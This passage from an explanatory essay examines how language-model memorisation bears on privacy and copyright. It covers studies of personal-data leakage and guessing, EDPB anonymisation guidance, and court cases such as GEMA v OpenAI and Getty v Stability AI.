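|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.9 | 28.0 | 78.2 |
| Original, told not to copy | 16.0 | 17.3 | 78.2 |
| With switch, copying allowed | 16.1 | 27.5 | 76.2 |
| With switch, copying discouraged | 7.6 | 10.5 | 71.9 |

The model kept almost all its ability to quote when copying was allowed. When copying was discouraged, its reproduction of both quotations and web passages fell by about 62%. The model had learned to respond to the switch, but not to distinguish a famous poem from other memorised text.

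Leaving the choice to the operator makes some sense, because the same words can be welcome in one setting and harmful in another. This is true even of the four test strings:

| Test string | Recall is useful when | Recall does harm when |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers counting upwards | A user wants a numbered list | They are the memorised answer to a test of arithmetic |
| Open-source licence | A programmer wants to release code under it | The model attaches it to code whose owner has not agreed to free use |
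| Telephone number seen once | Its owner is a plumber looking for customers | Its owner gave it only to friends |
| Chorus of a popular song | A critic quotes a line of it | An advertiser prints all of it without permission |

In every row the string is the same in both settings, so a test that examines only the string and the model can't distinguish the two settings. Whether recall does harm depends on who asks, what they do with the answer, and what the people affected have agreed to. ParaPO's switch reflects only the operator's wishes. Operator control may be enough for a poem, but the plumber and the person who gave a number only to friends have no say in how the switch is set, and the model still stores both numbers.

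## When reproduction exposes a person (2022–2026)

The plumber's number and the number given only to friends differ in where they came from and where their owners expected them to go. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) bases its account of privacy on this difference, drawing on Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. According to the theory, people share information in a particular setting with expectations about where it will go next, and breaking those expectations violates their privacy.

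The theory describes each flow of information by five features. One of the paper's examples is Bob, who texts a crisis helpline:

| Feature | Bob's messages |
|---|---|
| Whom the information is about | Bob |
| Sender | Bob |
| Recipient | A counsellor at the helpline |
| Type of information | Bob's mental health |
| Terms on which it may travel (the transmission principle) | Confidential, unless Bob is a danger to himself or others |

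A change in any of the five can change what people expect. The counsellor may tell the emergency services that Bob is in danger, but may not tell his employer. A model trained on the helpline's messages could repeat them to anyone.

### Why wording and frequency don't settle it

A definition of harm based on strings would need a way to recognise the harmful ones. That is hard even for an email address, since people write things like "first initial last name at gmail dot com", and many secrets have no format. In another of the paper's examples, Alice texts Bob that she is getting divorced. Bob tells Charlie and asks Alice about custody of her children. Deleting Alice's message leaves her secret in Bob's two messages. A filter for near copies would probably miss the question about custody, which reveals the divorce only to a reader who knows why people ask about custody.

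Duplicate counts don't reliably identify private information either. Under the k-eidetic definition, memorising rarer text is more worrying, but Brown and colleagues argued that no value of k marks the point where information stops being private. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about shell companies, for over a year before they published anything. If a model had been trained on their emails, the secret would have appeared many times in its training data. The journalists then published their findings but still had to keep their sources' names secret.

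Repetition also weakens differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one record can affect the finished model. Suppose that two sets of training data, D and D′, differ in a single record. The method guarantees that, for any set S of possible models,

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S)

where a smaller ε means stronger protection. For k records the factor grows to e^(kε). With ε = 1, one record can make an outcome at most 2.7 times as likely, but six records can make it about 400 times as likely. So if each forum post is a record, someone whose number appears in six posts has a much weaker guarantee than someone whose number appears in one. Brown and colleagues acknowledged that models usually leak less than the guarantee allows.

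They concluded that developers should train public models only on text that its writers intended for the public. Text isn't suitable just because it is accessible on the web, since people post other people's secrets there, and a model may retain a page after its author deletes it. This rule would keep private text out of the training data, but they conceded that it is hard to tell which text people meant to be public.

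Contextual integrity defines harm better than the definitions based on strings and counts, because it gives the right answer for both telephone numbers. But it does not provide a way to measure harm, because three of its five features (the sender, the intended recipient and the terms) are often missing from the text, and neither a person nor a program can then work them out by reading it.

### Did the model remember the address or guess it?

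Researchers who measure leaks of personal information have therefore mostly continued to count the strings a model reproduces. They prompt the model with the text before an email address, or with the address owner's name, and check whether it produces the address. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) objected in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* that the prompt often contains much of the answer.

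The test passages came from mC4, a public collection of web text, and covered 32 languages. Each contained a person's name, an email address and a telephone number. Three models trained on mC4 received the 100 tokens before the email address or telephone number as a prompt. A model scored a hit if its next 15 tokens, under greedy decoding, contained the complete address or number.

The researchers measured how much of the answer the prompt gave away:

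overlap = length of the longest run of characters found in both prompt and target / length of the target

They first convert everything to lower case and keep only letters and digits. For an email address, they score the part before the @ sign and the domain separately, leave out endings such as ".com", and average the two scores, weighted by length.

Suppose the prompt is "Orders to Priya Nair at Rivermill Bakery" and the address is p.nair@rivermill.com. Without its dot, the first part of the address is "pnair". The prompt contains four of those five letters in a row, so this part scores 0.8. The prompt contains all nine letters of "rivermill", so that part scores 1. The overlap is (5 × 0.8 + 9 × 1)/14 = 0.93. If the address were sunflower82@gmail.com, the overlap would be 0.25, entirely from chance two-letter matches.

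| Model size | Target | Hits | Hit rate | Average overlap, hits | Average overlap, misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 560 million | Email | 111 | 0.23% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 560 million | Telephone | 17 | 0.03% | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| 1.3 billion | Email | 364 | 0.75% | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| 1.3 billion | Telephone | 91 | 0.19% | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| 13 billion | Email | 527 | 1.08% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 13 billion | Telephone | 118 | 0.23% | 0.85 | 0.18 |

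When the researchers kept only prompts with an overlap below 0.5, the hit rate fell to near zero in every language. Half of the largest model's telephone hits were in French, where many of the numbers were near-duplicates. The researchers read the hits by hand and found that many prompts already contained most of the digits, for example in a fax number that differed from the target by one or two.

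A few hits don't fit this explanation. The largest model completed one address in a Belarusian passage with no overlap, and one telephone number in an English passage with an overlap of 0.20. These are the most likely cases of real memorisation in the study, and the address and number may each belong to a real person.

High overlap doesn't prove that a hit was a guess. Priya's address could have been priya.nair or nairp, and a model that had stored the right one would also produce it from a prompt with high overlap. A comparison with matched controls is more convincing, and Luo and colleagues assembled 16,826 further examples whose email addresses were not in the training data. At every overlap threshold, the largest model completed these about as often as the examples it had trained on, so most of its hits were probably guesses.

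They also tried prompts without the original text. Given a name, and sometimes the person's other contact detail, the largest model produced the right email address 0.06% of the time. Of these 172 hits, 143 were Gmail addresses, mostly built from the person's name in a common format. The model produced the right telephone number 12 times, always because the email address in the prompt contained the digits. When the researchers asked for lists of contact details, under 0.3% of the results were real, including 2,074 telephone numbers. The researchers call this leakage negligible. Some of the numbers may be chance matches, and without controls it's hard to know how many.

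The study shows that earlier counts of leaked addresses can include many guesses. It can't establish how much personal information current models have memorised, because the models it tested are small and old by the standards of 2026, and the hit rate for email addresses rose nearly fivefold from the smallest to the largest.

### A correct guess can still expose someone

Suppose a stranger asks a model for Priya Nair's email address. The address wasn't in the training data, but the model infers it correctly from her name and employer. The match isn't evidence of memorisation, but it can still harm Priya, because the stranger can reach her as easily as if the model had memorised her address. Brown and colleagues' standard covers this case because it requires that private information be neither reproducible nor inferable outside its original setting.

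One reply is that this is inference and needs a different remedy. If the model never stored the address, removing it from the training data or editing it out of the weights can't help. The developer would instead have to prevent the answer, for example by training the model to refuse requests for private individuals' contact details. Luo and colleagues warn that treating guesses as memories can misdirect such efforts. They point out that some editing methods start from lists of leaked details without checking whether the model had memorised them.

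The reply is right about the remedy, but it doesn't show that the guess is harmless. Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier studies overestimated the risk to privacy, but their experiments mainly show that those studies overestimated memorisation. The risk from a guess depends on how much it adds to what the stranger could do alone, and on whether the stranger can rely on it. A guessed email address usually adds little and is rarely reliable. Anyone can try a person's name followed by "@gmail.com", and a model that is right 0.06% of the time gives no reason to trust its answer. A memorised private telephone number is a more serious exposure, because nobody could have guessed it.

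### Planted biographies

Luo and colleagues used existing passages, so they couldn't control how often each detail occurred in the training data. Wei and colleagues controlled this in their Hubble models by training them in pairs, one on ordinary web text and the other on the same text with extra passages added. The added private material included biographies of invented people, each with details such as a birthplace, a university and an email address, as well as real court cases and chat logs. They also added passages from freely available books to represent copyrighted text, and benchmark questions to represent leaked tests.

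The researchers randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The texts that appeared 0 times served as matched controls.

One set of models was trained on 100 billion tokens and another on 500 billion, with the same texts added to both collections. A biography added sixteen times appears about once in every 6 billion tokens of the smaller collection and once in every 31 billion of the larger. Models trained on the larger collection memorised less on nearly every test, whether the text was private, a book passage or a benchmark question.

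Wei and colleagues therefore recommend diluting sensitive text by training on more data. This lowers the risk for the people already in the collection, but another 400 billion tokens from the web will contain other people's details, and the experiment did not measure those. They also recommend placing sensitive text early in training. When they added the texts only during the first quarter of training, the finished 1-billion-parameter model had not retained them. Adding them only during the last quarter led to more memorisation than spreading them evenly. But a developer who can identify sensitive text well enough to move it could usually delete it instead.

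The models also revealed more when the questioner already knew more about the person. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller collection filled in a biography's missing details with almost 100% accuracy when the collection held 16 copies of the biography and the prompt included most of it. The model was much less accurate when the prompt gave only the person's name. It also retained some types of detail better than others among email addresses, occupations and random identifiers, so a model can reveal one fact from a document and not another.

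The researchers also trained models on differently worded versions of each biography instead of identical copies. These models could still answer questions about the person. At high numbers of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on reworded versions did better when given only the name than the model trained on exact duplicates. This supports the objection to string-based definitions, because the model had stored a fact about a person rather than a particular sentence, and a test that looks for a matching passage could miss it.

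In another test, the models had to match a description of a person to one of ten usernames from the chats. The highest accuracy was 34%, for chats that appeared 64 times, compared with 10% for random guessing. This test requires both memorisation and inference, because the model has to remember the chats and work out what they reveal about the person.

Hubble's biographies follow a template, and its largest training set is small by commercial standards, so the exact numbers won't apply to other models.

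### When a model counts as anonymous

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, however often it occurs, but does not cover anonymous data. In September 2024, Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues guidance on applying the regulation consistently, whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. The board answered no in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), explaining that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if the developer never meant the model to reveal that data.

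For a model to count as anonymous, two things must both be very unlikely:

1. that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model;
2. that someone could obtain such data by querying it, whether on purpose or by accident.

The likelihood must be insignificant for every person whose data the developer used, taking into account all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A low average hit rate is therefore not enough, since a model could leak almost nothing overall and still reveal one person's telephone number. The EDPB suggested that regulators look at the results of simulated attacks, but warned that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tried. Regulators may also expect more testing of a public model than of one that only a company's employees can use.

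The opinion did not make clear how to treat guesses. One version of the second condition requires that no output relate to the people in the training data. Under a literal reading, a correct guess of Priya's address would violate this condition if her name were in the data, even if her address were not.

The EDPB adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) in July. According to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), the draft was open for comment until 30 October. One of its three criteria, called No Inference, tests whether someone could use the data to reach a conclusion that is both specific and meaningful. A conclusion is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. To be meaningful, it must be liable to affect that person's rights or interests, and it must depend on the data rather than on general knowledge or facts about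 the wider population.

One way to check this is to make two versions of the data, one with all the records and one without anything about the person. If the same conclusion follows equally well from both, it doesn't depend on that person's records. This applies the idea of counterfactual memorisation to a person instead of a passage. Removing everything about the person also avoids the problem of leftover copies, because all six forum posts with someone's number would be removed together. The EDPB states that inferences produced by prompting an AI model can fail the criterion, but a failure leads to further analysis and does not by itself establish that the model contains personal data.

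In one of the draft's examples, someone reads that green is a popular colour and concludes that Connor likes green. The conclusion is personal data about Connor, but the statement about green isn't. By the same reasoning, a correct guess of Priya's address is personal data, but it doesn't show that the model contains any. This separates memory from inference without treating the guess as harmless. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), another draft from July, also lists memorisation and inference as separate risks to individuals.

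The draft also considers how reliable an inference is. In another example, someone infers the salaries of a company's employees but gets only one right and can't tell which. The EDPB does not count this as a successful inference about the employee whose salary was correct.

Retraining a large model without one person's data is rarely practical. A developer would also have to find what others wrote about that person, such as Bob's message about Alice's divorce. The draft accepts other evidence, such as tracing how someone reached the conclusion or showing that general knowledge would have been enough. Matched controls like Luo and colleagues' unseen addresses could help with the second kind of evidence.

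The approaches reach different verdicts on three things that a model might reveal:

| Output | Contextual integrity | Cue-controlled test | EDPB's draft criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private number given only to friends | Violation if a stranger receives it | Evidence of memorisation, if the prompt lacks the digits | Fails: depends on the person's data |
| Plumber's advertised number | No violation if a customer receives it | Evidence of memorisation, if the prompt lacks the digits | Probably fails, for the same reason |
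| Email address guessed from a name | Violation if the owner kept it private | Not evidence of memorisation | Passes, though the address itself is personal data |

The test for anonymity therefore treats the plumber and the person who wanted privacy alike. It determines only whether the GDPR applies, and the GDPR permits many uses of personal data. For example, a developer can rely on a legitimate interest if the interests of the people affected don't outweigh it. The EDPB told regulators to consider what those people could reasonably expect, including whether their data were public, where the developer collected them, what privacy settings the site offered and how others might use the model. These factors resemble those considered under contextual integrity, and regulators could use them to distinguish the plumber's number from the private one.

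## When reproduction copies a protected work (2024–2026)

Copyright law and privacy law use different grounds to decide which copying is harmful. A model that recites a private telephone number doesn't infringe copyright, because the number is a fact and copyright doesn't protect facts. Reciting a song chorus can infringe the songwriter's rights, even though the chorus contains no secrets.

### What copyright protects

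Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, set out the American rules for computer scientists. Copying infringes copyright if three conditions hold:

1. The copied material is original expression, meaning the author's own creative choices of wording or form. Facts, ideas, methods and works in the public domain don't qualify.
2. The copier had access to the work and produced something substantially similar to its protected parts.
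3. No exception applies. The main American one is fair use, which permits some uses, such as criticism and parody, depending on the circumstances.

Most works mix protected and unprotected material. Courts deal with this by filtration, in which they remove everything copyright doesn't cover and compare only the rest. Suppose a newspaper prints: "The mayor resigned on Tuesday after losing a vote of confidence. She left by the side door, like a lodger behind on the rent." Filtration removes the facts (the resignation, the day and the vote) and the stock phrase "vote of confidence", leaving the remark about the lodger. A rival paper can report the resignation in its own words, but it may infringe if it prints that remark.

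The amount left after filtration determines how far protection extends. A work made up mostly of facts or functional material, like a typical news report, has thin protection, which protects only against verbatim or near-verbatim copying. A novel has thick protection, which extends to its characters, their relationships and the structure of the story, so even a thorough rewording can infringe.

Tests of memorisation don't follow these distinctions. An exact-match test flags a recited list of facts, which anyone may copy, and misses a paraphrase that takes a novel's plot and characters. A correct guess can still expose a private person, but copyright infringement requires copying, and a songwriter who writes the same line as another without having come across the other song has not copied it. If a work was in the training data, its owner can show access. Even then, text that any competent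 model could predict is likely to consist of facts, sequences and stock phrases, which filtration removes, so spurious memorisation is mostly harmless in copyright.

### Is the model itself a copy?

Courts and commentators largely agree that a model's output can be an infringing copy, but they disagree about whether its weights can be. American law defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive, reproduce or communicate the work, either directly or with a machine. If a model's weights meet this definition, a developer may infringe copyright by making the model, even if nobody ever prompts it for the work.

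Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, argue that a model's weights can be a copy of a text the model has memorised. They say a model has memorised a text if someone can reconstruct from it a near-exact copy of a substantial part of that text. The weights can be a copy even though nobody can point to the ones that hold a particular novel, just as a disc is a copy of a film even though nobody can read the film from its ones and zeros. Cooper and Grimmelmann accept that a model may produce the text only some of the time, but they require the probability to be high enough to rule out coincidence, which matched controls can establish.

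Haviv and colleagues reply that extracting a text from a model does not prove that the model contains a copy in the legal sense. They argue that courts have considered whether people can retrieve a work, not just whether the information is present. An encrypted file that nobody has the key to contains as much information as the original, but is arguably not a copy. Anyone can open an ordinary PDF with a standard program, whereas extraction often depends on what the attacker already knows. Researchers who extracted passages from *The Great Gatsby*, for example, prompted the model with other passages from the book. American courts have also tended to treat whoever chooses to make a copy as responsible for it. In a case about a remote television recording service, the court held that the subscribers who selected the programmes made the copies, not the company that ran the equipment.

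Lemley and Cooper answer the point about prompts in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, published in a law journal in November 2026. They argue that a prompt affects whether stored text comes out, but not whether the model stored it. They are right about storage, since a prompt containing one page of *Gatsby* doesn't contain the next page, and models almost never complete fifty tokens of unseen prose exactly. The point that retrieval depends on the prompt is harder to dismiss, and they build their own test on it.

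That test is functional. They expect American courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if extracting the work is straightforward, which divides works into three groups:

| How the work comes out | Example | Is there a copy in the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Reliably, from a short prompt | The first *Harry Potter* book, from Llama 3.1 70B | Probably |
| Only after hundreds or thousands of attempts | A work the model has stored more weakly | Probably not, though the output would be a copy |
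| Not at all, by any method tried | Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, from the same model | No |

The middle group is the difficult one. If a passage appears once in 1,000 attempts, the other 999 texts were not already stored in the model, so it seems arbitrary to say that the one infringing text was. Lemley and Cooper compare this with a video game that generates planets by a formula when the player arrives. A court would probably say that unvisited planets are not yet in the game. At the far extreme, a word processor can produce any novel, but only if the user types it in.

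Lemley and Cooper also give the opposing argument. A passage with a probability of one in 1,000 may still be far more likely than any alternative, each of which might have a probability of one in 100 million. A decoding method that searches for the most probable text could then return the passage every time. The same weights might therefore count as containing a copy under one method but not another, and a developer could become an infringer because researchers had published a better search method. They acknowledge that the answer may change as extraction research advances.

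Lemley and Cooper call the likely result unsatisfying as policy, mainly because of its consequences. A copy inside a model could infringe even if nobody sees the text. Each download of an openly released model would make another copy, so a company that publishes its weights would risk more liability than one that keeps similar weights on its own servers. Courts can also order the destruction of infringing copies, and the *New York Times* has asked for this remedy against OpenAI's models. A court could avoid these results by treating a copy that users can't practically reach as trivial or as fair use. Lemley and Cooper would prefer a rule that concerns only outputs. Lemley has represented defendants in several of the American cases, though he had no clients as of July 2026.

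Haviv and colleagues want the same rule but believe existing law already supports it. Lemley and Cooper doubt this, because American courts protect unpublished letters and have generally rejected the argument that a copy must communicate something to somebody. Lemley and Cooper's reading seems safer on this point.

### Infringement without memorisation

Haviv and colleagues go further and argue that memorisation is neither sufficient nor necessary for infringement. It is not sufficient because models often memorise facts, such as telephone numbers, and generic or functional text. The high proportion of boilerplate among recited passages supports this. Lemley and Cooper object that researchers have also extracted many creative works word for word. Both points can be true, because a novelist's complaint is just as strong if the model has also memorised 1,000 notices for every novel.

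Haviv and colleagues argue that a model can copy a protected work without memorisation, citing image models that draw Super Mario in poses and scenes that, as far as they know, match no training picture. Language models can likewise continue a story with its characters and fictional world intact but none of its wording. But any such model must have learned the character from somewhere, so it has stored the character rather than a particular picture or passage. The examples are strong evidence against tests that look for a matching passage, but weaker evidence that storage is irrelevant.

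In place of such tests, they propose four questions about each output:

1. Is it substantially similar to protected expression?
2. Is the similarity literal, or does it lie in characters and structure?
3. Does it persist when the prompt changes?
4. Would a similar output arise without access to the original?

Retraining the model without any copies of the work would answer the last question. The first requires a legal judgement, which no measurement of the model can supply.

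### Munich and London

In November 2025, courts in Germany and England ruled a week apart on whether a model contains copies, and reached opposite results.

In the German case, GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* lists Kristina Bach's "Atemlos" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken" among them. GEMA argued that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of them in response to simple questions. According to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court found that two versions of the GPT-4 model contained the lyrics in reproducible form, and held that this memorisation was itself an act of reproduction.

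Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* that the output was a second such act. The legal exception for text and data mining (analysing large collections by computer) covered the copying needed to assemble the training data but not the training itself. According to Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*, the court also rejected the argument that users were responsible, because the prompts were simple and OpenAI had chosen the training data and was responsible for the design of the models. The simplicity of the prompts weakens Haviv and colleagues' objection that extraction depends on the attacker's knowledge, at least for text that anyone can get by asking.

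GEMA won an injunction, disclosure of information and damages. It lost a further claim that ChatGPT had violated personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to the wrong people (Taylor Wessing, *Regional Court of Munich I*, 2025). The case is now before the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

On 31 July 2026, the same regional court again ruled largely for GEMA, in a case against the AI music company Suno. *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report in the German music magazine laut.de, lists six disputed songs, including "Mambo No. 5" and, again, "Atemlos". Suno may not reproduce them or use them for training without permission. Rath (2026), in *Klage der Gema*, reports that the company must also pay damages, but the judgment is not final.

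In the English case, which concerned photographs, Getty Images sued Stability AI, whose model Stable Diffusion generates pictures from text. Getty dropped its main claims about training because it accepted that there was no evidence that the training had happened in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its claims about outputs. The remaining claim, described in Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*, was secondary infringement, which is liability for importing or dealing in an article that one has reason to believe is an "infringing copy". According to Adde's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2026), Getty argued that making the weights would have infringed its copyright if Stability AI had made them in Britain. On 4 November 2025 the High Court held that the model was not an infringing copy. The court noted that the weights do not directly store the pixels of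 the training images.

In the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, the judge later gave Getty permission to appeal, calling the issue novel, important and one on which reasonable lawyers may differ. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty now argues an infringing copy need not involve an actual copy. According to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026. If the court accepts Getty's argument, a model could be an infringing copy in England whether or not it had memorised anything.

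The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because they applied different statutes to different media and considered different evidence. GEMA could show that the model produced lyrics on request, while Getty had obtained its watermark from Stable Diffusion by imitating the exact style of Getty's captions. A court that used Lemley and Cooper's functional test could have found a copy in GEMA's case and none in Getty's.

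An adviser to Europe's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini system gives answers that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The opinion does not bind the court, which may soon address the question itself.

### The litigation in New York

No American court has yet decided whether a model is a copy of what it has memorised. The most closely watched American litigation is about training. According to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026), a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft, brought by authors and by newspapers such as the *New York Times*, were consolidated before Judge Sidney Stein in April 2025. In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide without a trial whether training on the works was fair use. The publishers' claims cover 10.8 million works,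 according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

Both sides filed opposing briefs on 23 October. The news publishers argue that neither training on their articles nor retrieving them to answer users' questions is fair use (summarised in PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment*, 2026). OpenAI replies that training is transformative, which in copyright law means that it uses the articles for a new purpose. OpenAI also relies partly on the rarity of copying (summarised in PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion*, 2026). Its expert found 24 verbatim reproductions in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations.

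The rate is 1.2 verbatim copies per million conversations. If the sample is representative, this is good evidence that ordinary users seldom receive verbatim copies. It doesn't show how much the models have memorised, because most users never ask for a newspaper article and ChatGPT may block some copies before they reach the user. The count also leaves out near-verbatim copies. Even at this rate, a billion conversations would include about 1,200 verbatim copies.

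Outside briefs differ on how much such rates should matter. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, supports neither party and argues that training is highly transformative and that courts should judge a model by its outputs under realistic conditions. Haviv and colleagues take a similar position. The Copyright Alliance, which supports the publishers, argues that training is not transformative and that it damages a real market for licences. If so, a developer who trains without paying harms the publishers even if the model memorises nothing, and no measure of memorisation could detect that harm.

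The United States government has sided with OpenAI and Microsoft on fair use, as Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case* reports. Stein accepted 56 outside briefs on 6 November, and Hendrix wrote five days later that Stein had not yet ruled.

### A chorus and a licence

The chorus of a popular song is a hard case for technical definitions because it is short, widely copied and easy to elicit, yet still protected. Suppose a model recites all thirty words of a chorus when a user asks for the song by name. Filtration might remove a stock phrase such as "I love you", and perhaps a line that has become a common saying, but the particular sequence of lines would remain because it is the product of creative choices. Haviv and colleagues state that popularity alone does not end protection, which weakens only when expression becomes generic or functional. The output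 copies the chorus literally and would not arise without access to the song, so it infringes unless an exception applies, such as when a critic quotes a line.

A model can store and recite the MIT licence just as easily. The licence's wording is functional, because programmers copy it exactly to grant a standard set of permissions, and the licence requires anyone who passes on the software to include the text. Any copyright protection for the wording is probably thin, and its users want it reproduced. A model is more likely to cause legal trouble by reciting a programmer's code without the licence. Lemley and Cooper give a similar example from books. Models that have memorised nothing else from a book have often memorised its copyright notice, because the same wording appears in so many books, and memorising the notice does not infringe copyright.

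The filters that researchers have proposed for removing harmless matches treat the two texts as follows:

| Filter | Chorus | Open-source licence |
|---|---|---|
| Discard text with many copies | Discards it, wrongly | Discards it |
| Discard text that a model can complete after retraining without one copy | Discards it, wrongly | Discards it |
| Discard text too short for a fifty-token suffix | Discards it, wrongly | Keeps it |
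| Discard text that another large model also completes | Discards it, wrongly, if that model has stored the song | Discards it, if that model has stored the licence |
| Discard suffixes that largely repeat their prefix | Discards it, wrongly, if its lines repeat | Keeps it |
| Discard text that a model can complete after retraining without any copies or near copies | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Discard text that scores no higher than matched controls | Keeps it | Keeps it |

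A minimum length misclassifies both texts. At about 0.75 words per token, the chorus has forty tokens, too few to fill the usual suffix, whereas the licence has well over 150 words and fills it. Copyright has no such minimum, and copying a small part of a work is enough if that part contains more than a trivial amount of protected expression.

Filters based on predictability fail when they treat familiar text as text that anyone could have written. Haviv and colleagues come close to this mistake when they suggest using large models to assess how generic a work is, and treating a model's tendency to fall back on memorised text as a sign of generic content. A model falls back on a famous chorus because many pages have copied it, so this method could classify the chorus as generic, despite their own statement about popularity. A better method would count the separate works that use the words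 instead of the pages that contain them. Thousands of copies of the chorus would then count as one work, while "I love you" would still count as generic because it occurs in thousands of different songs.

Counting separate works would not remove the licence, which is also one text with many copies. A developer could remove it using a list of the standard open-source licences, which are few and public. Checking the remaining matches for protected works is much harder. Lemley and Cooper report that testing Llama models on about 0.1% of Books3, a collection of some 200,000 books, took more than a year of processor time. The developer would also need to know whether the copyright in each match had expired and whether its owner had given permission, and neither fact is in the model's weights.
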